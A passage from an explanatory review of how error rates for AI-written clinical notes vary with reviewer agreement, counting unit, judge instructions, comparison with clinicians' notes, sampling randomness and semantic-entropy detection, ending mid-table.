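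By the same formula, if a hospital copied the method with only three reviewers, their average score would have a reliability of about 0.49 on the content questions. Reaching 0.80 would take 13 reviewers.

### Why careful reviewers differ

Inference is a common cause of disagreement. Wrenn and colleagues defined a hallucination as information that a listener couldn't verify in the call recording. Some summaries described a patient's circulation as stable because the caller had given normal-sounding vital signs. Another listed hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function caused by liver disease, because the caller had mentioned an altered mental state and cirrhosis. The residents marked such statements as hallucinations without calling them inaccurate.

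They were applying the definition correctly, but a resident who thought of a hallucination as something false would not have flagged the same statements. Reviewers could disagree in the same way about the knee call. If the note said that the patient took ibuprofen "for knee pain", one reviewer might flag the reason because the patient never gave one, and another might think it too obvious to question.

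Wrenn and colleagues suggest separate categories for fabrication and valid inference. Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena and colleagues separated them in this way, labelling a phrase "deduction" if a clinician could reasonably infer it. Reviewers can still disagree about what counts as a deduction, but the separate label lets readers see how many of the reported problems are inferences.

Reviewers also disagree about omissions because they have to judge which information is relevant. The residents often praised the summaries of the transfer calls for leaving out unimportant conversation, but they also complained about missing test results, history and examination findings. The Belgian clinicians had a kappa of 0.198 for missing information, slightly lower than for hallucinations. Reviewers must also judge severity, though a written scale seems to keep differences small. When a physician graded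 20 missing facts using the severity scale of Fox and colleagues, 70% of the grades matched those already assigned and the rest were one grade away.

Reviewers also miss evidence. A clinician who overlooks one line in a long record will call a supported statement unsupported. The residents in the transfer study had the recordings but no transcripts, so a misheard word could have the same effect. Omissions may be especially hard to find because, as Biro suggests in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, a clinician has to remember the visit to notice what the note lacks.

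Tiredness probably adds to these mistakes, although none of these studies measured its effect. Each Belgian clinician had to answer nearly 2,900 questions. The researchers couldn't tell how long people had worked, because the software recorded only when they started and finished.

Vague instructions can make reviewers disagree even when none of them has missed anything. The model in the Belgian study was told to "show temporary medication", and clinicians interpreted this differently when they judged its summaries. One letter listed vitamin D at admission but not at discharge, and the model labelled it "unchanged". Some clinicians called this a hallucination because of the missing discharge entry. Most of the supposed medication hallucinations also concerned whether a drug had started, stopped or changed, rather than which drug it was.

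General quality scales are even vaguer. The residents' eight scores came from a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, a widely used scale for clinical notes. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Walker, Wang and colleagues in which reviewers rated 220 emergency-department notes twice on the nine-item version. The correlation between reviewers was only 0.07, and the scores depended more on the reviewer than on the note.

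Finally, some reviewers are stricter than others. In the transfer study, one resident helped to score all five summaries with the worst agreement and gave the lower average score on four of them. This resident, who also wrote detailed comments about missing information that could change treatment, mistakes in timing, and inferences, may have been the most careful reviewer in the group. Wrenn and colleagues acknowledge that the others may have been lenient, because all the residents knew what result the researchers hoped for.

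The Belgian study also had an outlier, but Deschepper and colleagues suspect that starting and finishing late affected this person's answers. Dropping an outlier to improve the agreement figure could therefore remove either the worst reviewer or the best one, and only the reviewer's comments are likely to show which.

### Turning three opinions into one label

Testing a checker requires one reference label per statement, so researchers have to resolve these disagreements. For VeriFact-BHC, the dataset behind *VeriFact*, Chung and colleagues recruited 25 clinicians from specialties including anaesthesia, paediatrics, internal medicine and emergency medicine. Each clinician labelled every statement for 12 randomly assigned patients, so that three clinicians labelled each of the 13,290 statements.

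The clinicians saw one statement at a time, without the summary it came from, and did not know whether a person or a model had written it. They could search the patient's notes in a PDF. Labeling took 1,618 hours, or about 65 hours per clinician and just under two and a half minutes per label.

The table gives the average agreement between pairs of clinicians, with AC1 in brackets. The last column covers only the statements that at least one of the three clinicians labelled Not Supported, meaning the record contradicted the statement or only partly supported it.

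| Statements | All | At least one "Not Supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims from model-written summaries | 88.5% (0.88) | 34.0% (0.09) |
| Sentences from model-written summaries | 84.7% (0.83) | 31.4% (0.06) |
| Atomic claims from clinicians' summaries | 73.3% (0.64) | 33.2% (0.02) |
| Sentences from clinicians' summaries | 66.6% (0.52) | 32.1% (0.00) |

Reviewers disagreed more about sentences than about atomic claims, partly because one label had to cover several facts in a sentence. Clinicians' summaries, which contained fragments and outside information, were harder to label than the model's.

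Some of the fall in agreement in the last column is inevitable, because choosing statements that at least one clinician rejected removes every case in which all three agreed that the record supported the statement. Three clinicians form three pairs, and only one pair agrees when the vote is two to one. A group made up only of two-to-one votes would therefore score 33%.

Even so, all three clinicians rarely agreed that a statement was "Not Supported", meaning contradicted or only partly supported. They chose three different labels for 478 statements, or 14% of the 3,402 in the last column, and in each case one of the labels must have been Not Supported. Average agreement was about a third despite these three-way splits, so all three clinicians must have chosen Not Supported for roughly 4–8% of the group.

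Chung and colleagues used the majority label wherever at least two clinicians agreed. Two more physicians independently labelled the 478 statements that had received three different answers. If there was still no majority, the two discussed the statement, and a third physician broke any ties. This process, called adjudication, gives every statement a final label.

A majority vote removes many individual mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 94% of the time on a yes-or-no question and err independently, the majority is right 99% of the time. But a vote can't correct a mistake that most reviewers share. If two clinicians miss an allergy entry on page 200 and the third finds it, the majority label will be wrong. In VeriFact-BHC, only three-way splits went to adjudication, so nobody would look at that statement again.

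The final label also does not show how close the vote was. The agreement figures imply that reviewers were not unanimous on about one in six atomic claims from the model-written summaries and nearly half of the sentences from clinicians' summaries. A checker that agrees with the lone dissenter on one of these is penalized as much as one that gets an obvious statement wrong. Reporting accuracy separately for unanimous and split statements would distinguish these two kinds of error.

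Training reviewers on shared examples is another way to reduce disagreement. Chung and colleagues instead wanted labels that represented the average clinician, so they included people with different levels of training and experience. Even with a manual, a recorded demonstration and a question-and-answer session, many of the Belgian clinicians didn't follow the instructions for marking errors, and the researchers couldn't analyse their written explanations. Training can also raise agreement without making the labels more correct. Reviewers told to flag every inference will agree more often, but a clinician outside the study may still think the inferences belong in the note.

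Wrong reference labels can make a good system look bad. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), which tests answers to questions about hospital records, an emergency physician reviewed an automatic scorer's work on 120 questions and traced 63% of its false negatives to errors in the reference answers. For example, software had confused drugs ordered in hospital with drugs prescribed at discharge, and had taken "history of" a condition to mean the condition was over. This was one physician's view, but it suggests researchers should recheck the reference label before counting a disagreement as the checker's mistake.

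### Testing the claim that a checker beats clinicians

The VeriFact preprint suggests that its system beats the average clinician because the system matched the final labels more often than clinicians agreed with one another. This comparison is misleading. Two clinicians can disagree because either one is wrong, so their agreement with each other can be lower than each clinician's agreement with the final labels.

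Suppose two reviewers are each right 94% of the time on a yes-or-no question and err independently. Both are right 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of the time and both are wrong 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of the time, so they agree on only 88.7% of questions. A checker that is right 90% of the time would appear to beat that figure, even though it makes ten mistakes per 100 questions and each reviewer makes six.

In VeriFact-BHC, the average clinician matched the final label on an estimated 94% of atomic claims. This estimate is based on the 88.5% agreement between pairs of clinicians and doesn't assume that their mistakes were independent. In a two-to-one vote, one of the three pairs agrees, while two of the three clinicians match the majority. The average clinician's match with the majority label is therefore halfway between the pairwise agreement and 100%, apart from a small correction for three-way splits.

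| Model-written summaries | Two clinicians agreed | Average clinician matched the final label (estimate) | VeriFact matched the final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 94% | 88.8% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92% | 92.7% |

On this estimate, VeriFact was about level with the average clinician on sentences and about five percentage points worse on atomic claims. The comparison somewhat favours the clinicians, because their votes helped decide the final labels. It also favours VeriFact, because its figures come from whichever of its many settings agreed best with those labels.

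Pairwise agreement can also overstate clinicians' accuracy. If they tend to make the same mistakes, for example by not searching the nursing notes, they will agree on wrong answers. A fairer test would fix the checker's settings in advance, then score both the checker and the clinicians against labels from a separate panel that had enough time to search each record thoroughly.

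## How the counting unit and the review standard change the error rate

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026). Differences between models and tasks account for some of this range. But researchers can also get very different rates from the same notes, depending on what they count and how readily their reviewers call something an error.

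The knee note, for example, has an error rate of 75% if the unit is the sentence, 57% if it is the claim and 100% if it is the whole note.

### From sentences to notes

The 1.47% comes from Asgari and colleagues, who had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of primary-care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and methods, each producing 25 notes, or 450 in total. Fifty doctors took part in the review, with two checking each note and a senior clinician settling their disagreements. Asgari and colleagues counted hallucinations by sentence in the note and omissions by sentence in the transcript.

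| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 191 | 1,712 |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Share of those sentences | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Rated major | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |

The doctors found nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, but the omission rate was only a little over twice the hallucination rate. This is because omissions were counted as a percentage of transcript sentences and hallucinations as a percentage of note sentences, and the transcripts contained almost four times as many sentences as the notes. A hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission, but there were still more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

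A clinician signs a whole note, so the share of notes with an error may matter more than the share of sentences. The notes averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of being hallucinated, about 65% of notes that long would contain no hallucinations (0.9853^29) and about 35% would contain at least one. The share with at least one would be 14% for notes of 10 sentences and 59% for notes of 60.

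The real share of affected notes is probably below 35% because errors cluster. If the 191 hallucinations always came in groups of five, they would affect only 38 notes, or 8%. One of the 18 experiments produced 54 of the hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total, in under 6% of the notes. Allowing for that experiment alone lowers the estimate to about 32%, even if all 25 of its notes were affected. Errors probably also cluster within the other experiments, since a confusing consultation can lead to several wrong sentences in the same note.

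The experiments also show how much the prompt matters. Each row below covers 25 notes:

| Method | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt (experiment 3) | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Revised template and style rules (experiment 8) | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Output in fixed fields, after several revisions (experiment 11) | 2 | 0 | 54 |
| Model lists the facts first, then writes the note (experiment 5) | 25 | 47 | 188 |

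The instructions in experiment 8's revised prompt included reporting important negative findings, keeping quantities and marking a problem's status as "unknown" if the transcript didn't give it. Asgari and colleagues describe the fall in major hallucinations from four to one as a 75% reduction, but with numbers this small, the fall could easily be chance. If the two prompts were equally good, five errors would split at least as unevenly as four to one more than a third of the time. The fall in major omissions from 24 to 10 is better evidence of an improvement.

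Having the model list the facts before writing made the notes much worse, although the same step often helps a checker. If the model drops or distorts a fact in its list, that fact will probably be missing or wrong in the note too.

The 1.47% figure is therefore an average over good and bad methods, not the rate for any single product. It apparently also includes one set of notes that clinicians wrote for comparison. The model dates from 2023, and all the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts.

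### An audit of three commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues counted affected notes instead of sentences when they audited three commercial scribes in August 2026. They used 142 consultations, none with a real patient: 57 were recordings of UK clinicians with actors, 45 were simulated American consultations, and the researchers wrote the other 40. In 30 of the 40 they wrote, they planted details that scribes tend to get wrong. One scribe produced two versions of nearly every note, which brought the total to 565 notes.

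The audit had four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, read each note twelve times. Eleven readings looked for one particular kind of error each, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they produced 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model discarded the candidates it considered unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separately compared each remaining candidate with the full note and transcript. Their instructions told them to reject it if they could reasonably defend the note.
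4. A third model, GPT-5.4, decided the 812 cases on which they disagreed.

The panel upheld 618 candidates, or about one in ten. These appeared in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

The largest group of upheld errors concerned allergies and medication (111). The next largest were invented names or sexes (93), diagnoses the clinician had stated but the note left out (53, all from one scribe), vague times turned into calendar dates (44), and examination findings from remote consultations (42). Without the invented names, sexes and dates, which access to the patient's record might have prevented, the share of affected notes falls to 24.8%.

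The 618 upheld candidates include duplicates, because several readings often found the same error. When a model grouped the findings that a single correction would fix, about 265 distinct errors remained. Grouping the findings by the similarity of their descriptions gave between 352 and 529. Duplicates don't change the share of affected notes, since a note counts once however many findings it has.

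The audit also shows directly that upheld findings cluster in some notes. Notes had 1.09 upheld findings on average, but more than half had none and one had 18. If the findings had been independent, about 67% of notes would have had at least one. Even with only 265 distinct errors, the figure would have been about 37%. The audit found 31.3%.

The 31.3% is close to the 35% calculated from Asgari and colleagues' results, but the two figures count different errors. The 35% covers only hallucinations, including minor ones. The audit's figure includes omissions but leaves out errors that a model classified as unimportant. If the earlier study's omissions were counted too, nearly every one of its notes would probably contain an error.

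The error rate also depended on which consultations were used. Of the notes from the UK recordings, 43.4% were affected, compared with 13.5% of those from the ten consultations that a researcher wrote without planned traps. An audit with a larger share of UK recordings would have reported a higher overall rate for the same three scribes.

### Changing only the instruction

Fox and colleagues then tested how much the result depended on the reviewers. They had Claude Opus 5 review all 1,295 remaining candidates from 115 notes, about a fifth of the total, again with a different instruction. The model, its settings, the notes and the transcripts stayed the same.

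The original, strict instruction told the model to reject a candidate error if it was a paraphrase, a normal documentation convention, a justified inference or clinically immaterial, or if the model was uncertain. The lenient instruction told the model to accept a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice".

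| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Share upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 134 | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new instruction increased the number of upheld errors more than eightfold. It changed 902 verdicts from "reject" to "uphold" and none in the other direction, so the model was applying a lower threshold rather than answering at random. Using the same model on the same notes, a hospital could report that just over a quarter of them contain an error or that nearly all of them do, depending on the instruction.

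The choice of model had a smaller but still large effect. With the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. The full panel's results were close to those of Claude Opus 5 alone, because the third model usually agreed with Claude when the two reviewers disagreed.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the instruction mattered most, because the two versions differ in how they treat uncertainty, minor errors, inference and documentation habits, and in the questions they end with. A hospital that wanted to count minor errors but still allow reasonable inferences would need its own instruction, and its rate would probably fall between the rates from these two versions.

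The instruction also changed which errors the model upheld. In the sample, the strict panel upheld 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. In the full audit, the panel upheld 32.2% of candidate errors involving a wrong dose or measurement but only 6.1% of those involving omissions. Doses are easy to check, but a reviewer can nearly always argue that a note didn't need a missing detail.

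This probably helps explain why omissions made up 23.1% of the audit's errors, compared with 54% to 86% in the earlier studies that Fox and colleagues cite. Those studies mostly used human reviewers with their own thresholds. The figures were much closer when the researchers compared the audit with a study that also measured the share of notes affected. Omissions affected 15.4% of notes in the audit and 18% in that study, a pilot in which physicians assessed their own AI-drafted notes.

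The choice of standard also affects how a buyer would compare products. Under the strict standard, the share of candidates that the panel upheld was about four and a half times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient standard, the ratio was only 1.2, and the second and third scribes changed places. One scribe also received the consultations as transcripts while the others received audio, so Fox and colleagues decline to rank them.

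### What the clinicians' checks can settle

Two clinicians checked samples of the panel's decisions without knowing which candidates it had upheld. One was an author of the audit, and the other was not otherwise involved in it.

| | Upheld by the panel | Rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Physician author | 20 of 21 judged genuine | 9 of 9 judged genuine |
| Independent clinician | 12 of 12 judged genuine | 4 of 4 judged genuine |

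The first column suggests that few of the 618 findings are false alarms, and the second suggests that the panel rejected many real errors. The 13 rejected candidates came from a group of 1,697 that the panel rated highly important but did not uphold. If all 1,697 were real errors, the total would be nearly four times as high.

The two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 candidates they saw. Nearly all the candidates may have been real, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a specific complaint about a note. Including some deliberately false complaints in the sample would have helped to separate these explanations. The clinicians judged different candidates, so their agreement with each other is unknown.

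The clinicians did not read whole notes to look for errors that the models had missed, and nobody checked the 7,780 candidates that the first model discarded as unimportant. The checks therefore can't establish whether the true share of affected notes is closer to 28% or 97%. There may be no single true share until someone decides whether to count trivial errors and facts under the wrong heading.

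Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in persuading buyers that error rates need careful measurement. They didn't use their own product in the audit, and they published their instructions, the model versions and the findings. They didn't publish the scribes' notes because some products' terms restrict this, so other researchers can repeat the method but can't check individual verdicts against the notes.

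### Two examples from vendors

*Beyond Literal Summarization*, a paper from the documentation vendor Augnito, reports that changing the judge reduced the average hallucination rate from 35.2% to 9.1% for the same notes, which came from 100 consultations. The first judge accepted only what the transcript explicitly stated, while the second also accepted paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences. The stricter instruction gave the higher rate here because it set a higher bar for accepting statements in the note. In the scribe audit, the strict instruction gave the lower rate because it set a higher bar for accepting complaints about the note. Describing a review standard as "strict" is therefore not enough, since a strict standard can raise or lower the error rate.

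Counting inferences as supported explains only part of the fall in the error rate. The second judge could also look up medical terms and drug names, search every section of the extracted facts, and follow a five-step procedure. Some of the first judge's flags were mistakes about wording. It flagged "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and lisinopril because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril. Most reviewers would accept both statements, whatever they thought about inference.

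Other changes are more debatable. For example, the second judge accepted "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist", although the physician never mentioned a referral to a gastroenterologist. The advice fits clinical guidelines, but the note presents it as part of the physician's plan.

The human annotators' rate was 10.4%, which the researchers take as evidence that the second judge is close to clinical opinion. But similar averages don't show that the judge and the annotators flagged the same statements. The paper's sample note gives the patient a "15 pack-year" smoking history, equivalent to a pack a day for 15 years, but in the transcript he said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. The second judge's rules should reject this claim. The paper's comparison of the two judges doesn't list it, so it's unclear whether either judge caught it.

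Fox and colleagues describe a second vendor study, a 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues that compares AI notes with clinicians' notes for 385 simulated consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2%. The rates alone don't show whether the clinicians missed errors, the automated reviewer flagged acceptable text, or both, but publishing both rates at least shows readers that the result depends on the review method.

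### The same standard applied to clinicians' writing

Clinicians also write statements that the source doesn't support, so a rate for AI notes is hard to interpret without one for human notes. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Clinical Notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), a study by the scribe company Suki, compared AI and physician notes for 97 outpatient consultations. Two specialists reviewed each note without knowing who had written it and answered yes or no to whether it contained a hallucination. They found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

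This comparison is fairer than most because the physicians wrote their notes from only the recording and transcript, so they couldn't draw on a previous visit or something they had seen in the room. The AI notes still did worse, but without the physicians' notes, a reader might have attributed all of the 31% to AI. The 11-point difference doesn't mean that AI makes errors in only 11% of notes, because some of the hallucinations in the physicians' notes may be real errors, and others may be harmless statements that the reviewers' standard was too strict to allow.

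The yes-or-no question was a weak measure. Suki's *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* later reported that raters in a test on 84 pairs of notes could not agree on what counted as a hallucination.

Comparing doctor-written with model-written text is unfair to the doctors when they had information that the reviewers lack. For *Medical Expert Annotations of Unsupported Facts in Doctor-Written and LLM-Generated Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2025), two senior medical students marked unsupported facts in 100 doctor-written and 100 model-written discharge instructions. To keep the work manageable, the students checked each text against only one section of the hospital record. The researchers warn that unsupported facts in the doctors' text usually shouldn't count as errors, because the doctors had other sources of information.

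A model trained on such text can learn to add similar details, even though it has no access to what the doctor knew. The doctors' original statements were legitimate, but training on them caused some of the model's errors. When Hegselmann and colleagues removed the unsupported facts from the examples used to train Meta's Llama 2 model, its hallucinations fell from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary.

The gap can be even larger outside patient records. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026) used a panel of five models to check summaries of cancer research against each article's title and abstract. The panel labelled 40.6% of the facts in human-written summaries for the public as hallucinations, compared with 9.6% in model-written scientific summaries. The two sets covered different articles and had different readers,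 and the human writers probably added background to help the public understand the research, so the difference isn't good evidence that people invent more than models do.

Some studies use clinicians' notes as clean examples and count every flag on them as a false alarm. In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), some of these flags marked real defects in the notes, while others concerned documentation conventions.

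Comparisons with published human error rates also depend on which errors are counted. Asgari and colleagues report that their best methods made fewer major errors than human note-takers. They compare experiment 8, which had one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes, with an earlier study's average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. But the human figures, as quoted, are not limited to major errors. With minor omissions included, experiment 8 averaged 3.4 omissions per note, slightly below the human average of four. The model did less well in their own direct comparison, where clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions.

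To test whether AI notes are safer or more error-prone than clinicians' notes, researchers should therefore give the clinician and the model the same source, hide each note's author from the reviewers, and apply one written standard to both sets. The gap between the two could still change under a different standard, as the gaps between the three scribes did. Reporting it under both a strict and a lenient standard would show whether the conclusion depends on the standard.

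### What a published rate must state

Many studies leave out details that readers need to compare their error rates. In a review of 216 studies of medical summarization, Khoruzhaya and colleagues found that 98% cited no reporting standard. Under their 24-item checklist, researchers should publish their prompts in full, identify the model judge and its version, describe the human annotators and their agreement, and justify the sample size.

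The evidence on units and review standards suggests that a study should also state:

- The unit. "3% of sentences" needs the average number of sentences per note, and the study should report how many notes were affected as well as how many errors there were. For omissions, it should make clear whether the percentage refers to the note or the transcript.
- The source available to the writer and to the reviewer, if these differ.
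- The exact rule for inferences, minor errors and facts in the wrong section. When Fox and colleagues examined 40 omissions that their panel had rejected, ten were rejections because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.
- How the reviewers searched for errors, and what they didn't look for. The scribe audit didn't search for biased language, so it can't show that the notes contained none.
- The mix of consultations, with a confidence interval that allows for several notes from the same consultation. Such notes tend to share errors, so treating them as independent makes the result look more precise than it is.
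- The rate for clinicians' notes under the same conditions, or a clear statement that the study has no such comparison.

"31.3% of notes contain an error" gives too little information about the scribe audit's result. The audit covered 565 notes from 142 simulated or scripted consultations. Of these notes, 31.3% had at least one error that a model considered important and a panel of models upheld under an instruction to reject doubtful cases. In a sample of 115 notes, the figure was 27.8% under that instruction and 96.5% when one of the models applied a lenient instruction. The audit had no clinician-written notes for comparison.

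## Why the same input gives different answers, and what comparing them can detect

An error rate also depends on which draft the reviewers read. If a scribe processes the same recording twice, it may include an examination in one note and leave it out of the other. Testers repeat runs to measure this variation, as in the repeatability test of SmartGuideline, but the variation can also help find individual errors. Details that a model makes up often change from run to run. For example, a model gave Kalai three different birthdays in three attempts.

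### How a model chooses the next word

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* gives this sampling as the reason the same model can respond differently to the same clinical prompt. Each choice affects the later ones, so one different word can change the rest of a note.

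A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If p is a token's original probability and T is the temperature:

Adjusted probability = p^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

Suppose the knee note has reached "Takes ibuprofen 400 mg" and only three tokens could plausibly follow:

| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
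| "three" (times daily) | 50% | 65.8% | 91.9% | 100% |
| "once" (yesterday) | 30% | 23.7% | 7.1% | 0% |
| "as" (needed) | 20% | 10.5% | 0.9% | 0% |

The formula doesn't work at temperature zero, so the software takes the most probable token each time, which is called greedy decoding. Here it would make the same error in every note, writing "three times daily".

Lowering the temperature therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o questions from the UK's specialist exams in obstetrics and gynaecology. The model got 51% right at temperature 0.2 and 50% at temperature 1.

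### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Greedy decoding should produce the same text every time, but it often doesn't. One reason is that computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a limited number of digits, so rounding can make a total depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which it rounds to 1,010.

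Under greedy decoding, such a small difference changes the text only if the two most probable tokens are almost equally probable. Rounding also affects random sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding significantly changes token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but has almost no effect on those near 0 or 1.

The order of addition changes mainly because of batching, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (September 2025). A server processes several users' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. The software splits up long sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same request can produce slightly different numbers at different times. Other users' text doesn't get into the answer.

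When the researchers repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, they got identical results. This is evidence against a common alternative explanation, that answers vary because a chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order.

They then gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city. The experiment counted different texts, so it doesn't show how often the facts changed.

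The fix was to use calculation routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" routines, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, the first version of the new routines took 55 seconds and an improved version took 42 seconds.

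The slowdown can be greater on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when a single request needed identical results, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the server's output fell by 56%. Some widely used server software has begun to adopt batch-invariant routines, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), but a hospital would have to ask its vendor whether they are switched on.

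Answers could still differ with the number or version of the chips, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are especially sensitive to these changes because an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

A vendor may also update the model without announcing it. For *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension*, researchers gave each patient case to the models once, in February 2026. They chose not to repeat the test months later because they couldn't have told whether a different answer came from chance or an update.

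### Measuring disagreement by meaning

Comparing answers word for word exaggerates their differences, because "one tablet yesterday" and "a single dose the day before" mean the same thing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues instead compare meanings to detect "confabulations", which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

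The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. Another language model usually decides this.
3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

The measure of spread is called semantic entropy:

Semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ

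Here pᵢ is the probability of group i, and Σ means the sum over all groups. The standard version calculates pᵢ from the model's token probabilities. A simpler "discrete" version sets pᵢ to the share of answers in group i, so it also works with commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

Suppose someone gives a model the transcript of the knee call and asks ten times how often the patient takes ibuprofen:

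| Meaning of the answer | Answers | pᵢ | −pᵢ × ln pᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times a day | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| One tablet, yesterday | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| When needed | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The semantic entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed, 0.33 if they split nine to one, and 2.30 if all ten differed. A developer chooses a threshold and treats answers to any question with higher entropy as unreliable. Some studies use base-10 logarithms, which would give 0.35 instead of 0.80, so a published threshold can't be interpreted without knowing the base.

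A high score shows that the answers disagree but not which one is right. In this example, a system that chose the most common answer would be wrong.

Researchers usually measure detection with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79. Entropy that ignored meaning scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70. The tested models, such as Llama 2, are now old.

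### Comparing a long text claim by claim

Ten notes of the same consultation would almost certainly all differ somewhere. If a checker grouped whole notes by meaning, each note would probably form its own group, and the score would not help identify which statements were wrong. For longer texts, researchers therefore check one sentence or claim at a time.

SelfCheckGPT, as *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, has the model write a main answer at temperature 0 and several more at temperature 1. It then compares each sentence of the main answer with all the other answers. *RadFlag* (Zhang, 2024) applies a similar method to radiology reports that a model writes from images. It samples several reports and flags claims that the others don't consistently support.

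Farquhar and colleagues turn each claim into questions, ask the model each question three times, and calculate the semantic entropy of the new answers together with the original claim. They tested this method on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. The method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

Suppose a scribe writes the knee note and then ten more notes from the same call. The counts below are invented:

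| Claim in the first note | New notes that make the claim | What the call contained |
|---|---|---|
| The knee pain has lasted one week | 10 | The same |
| The ibuprofen dose is 400 mg | 3 | The same |
| The patient takes ibuprofen three times daily | 4 | One tablet |
| A clinician examined the knee | 2 | No examination |
| The patient has no known drug allergies | 10 | Nothing about allergies |

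A checker that flagged every claim found in fewer than half of the new notes would catch the examination and the frequency. It would also wrongly flag the dose, which is correct but missing from most of the notes. It would miss the allergy line, because the scribe wrote it every time.

What a comparison can detect also depends on the scoring rule. The detector in *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares a claim with 25 new answers and sorts them by whether they support it, contradict it or do neither. It then scores the claim by the entropy over these three groups. If none of the 25 answers mentions an invented detail, they all fall into the "neither" group and the entropy is zero, the same score as for a claim that all 25 support. Counting the answers that support the claim would avoid this problem.

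### Results on medical questions

Most clinical tests of semantic entropy have used exam-style questions rather than notes. Penny-Dimri and colleagues used more than 1,600 exam questions with short written answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested ten open models on multiple-choice questions from 11 specialties. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models multiple-choice questions about medical images.

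All three studies sampled ten answers per question. The last column of the table gives the AUROC of a score that takes less computation and is based on the model's token probabilities.

| Study | Questions | Models | Semantic entropy | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
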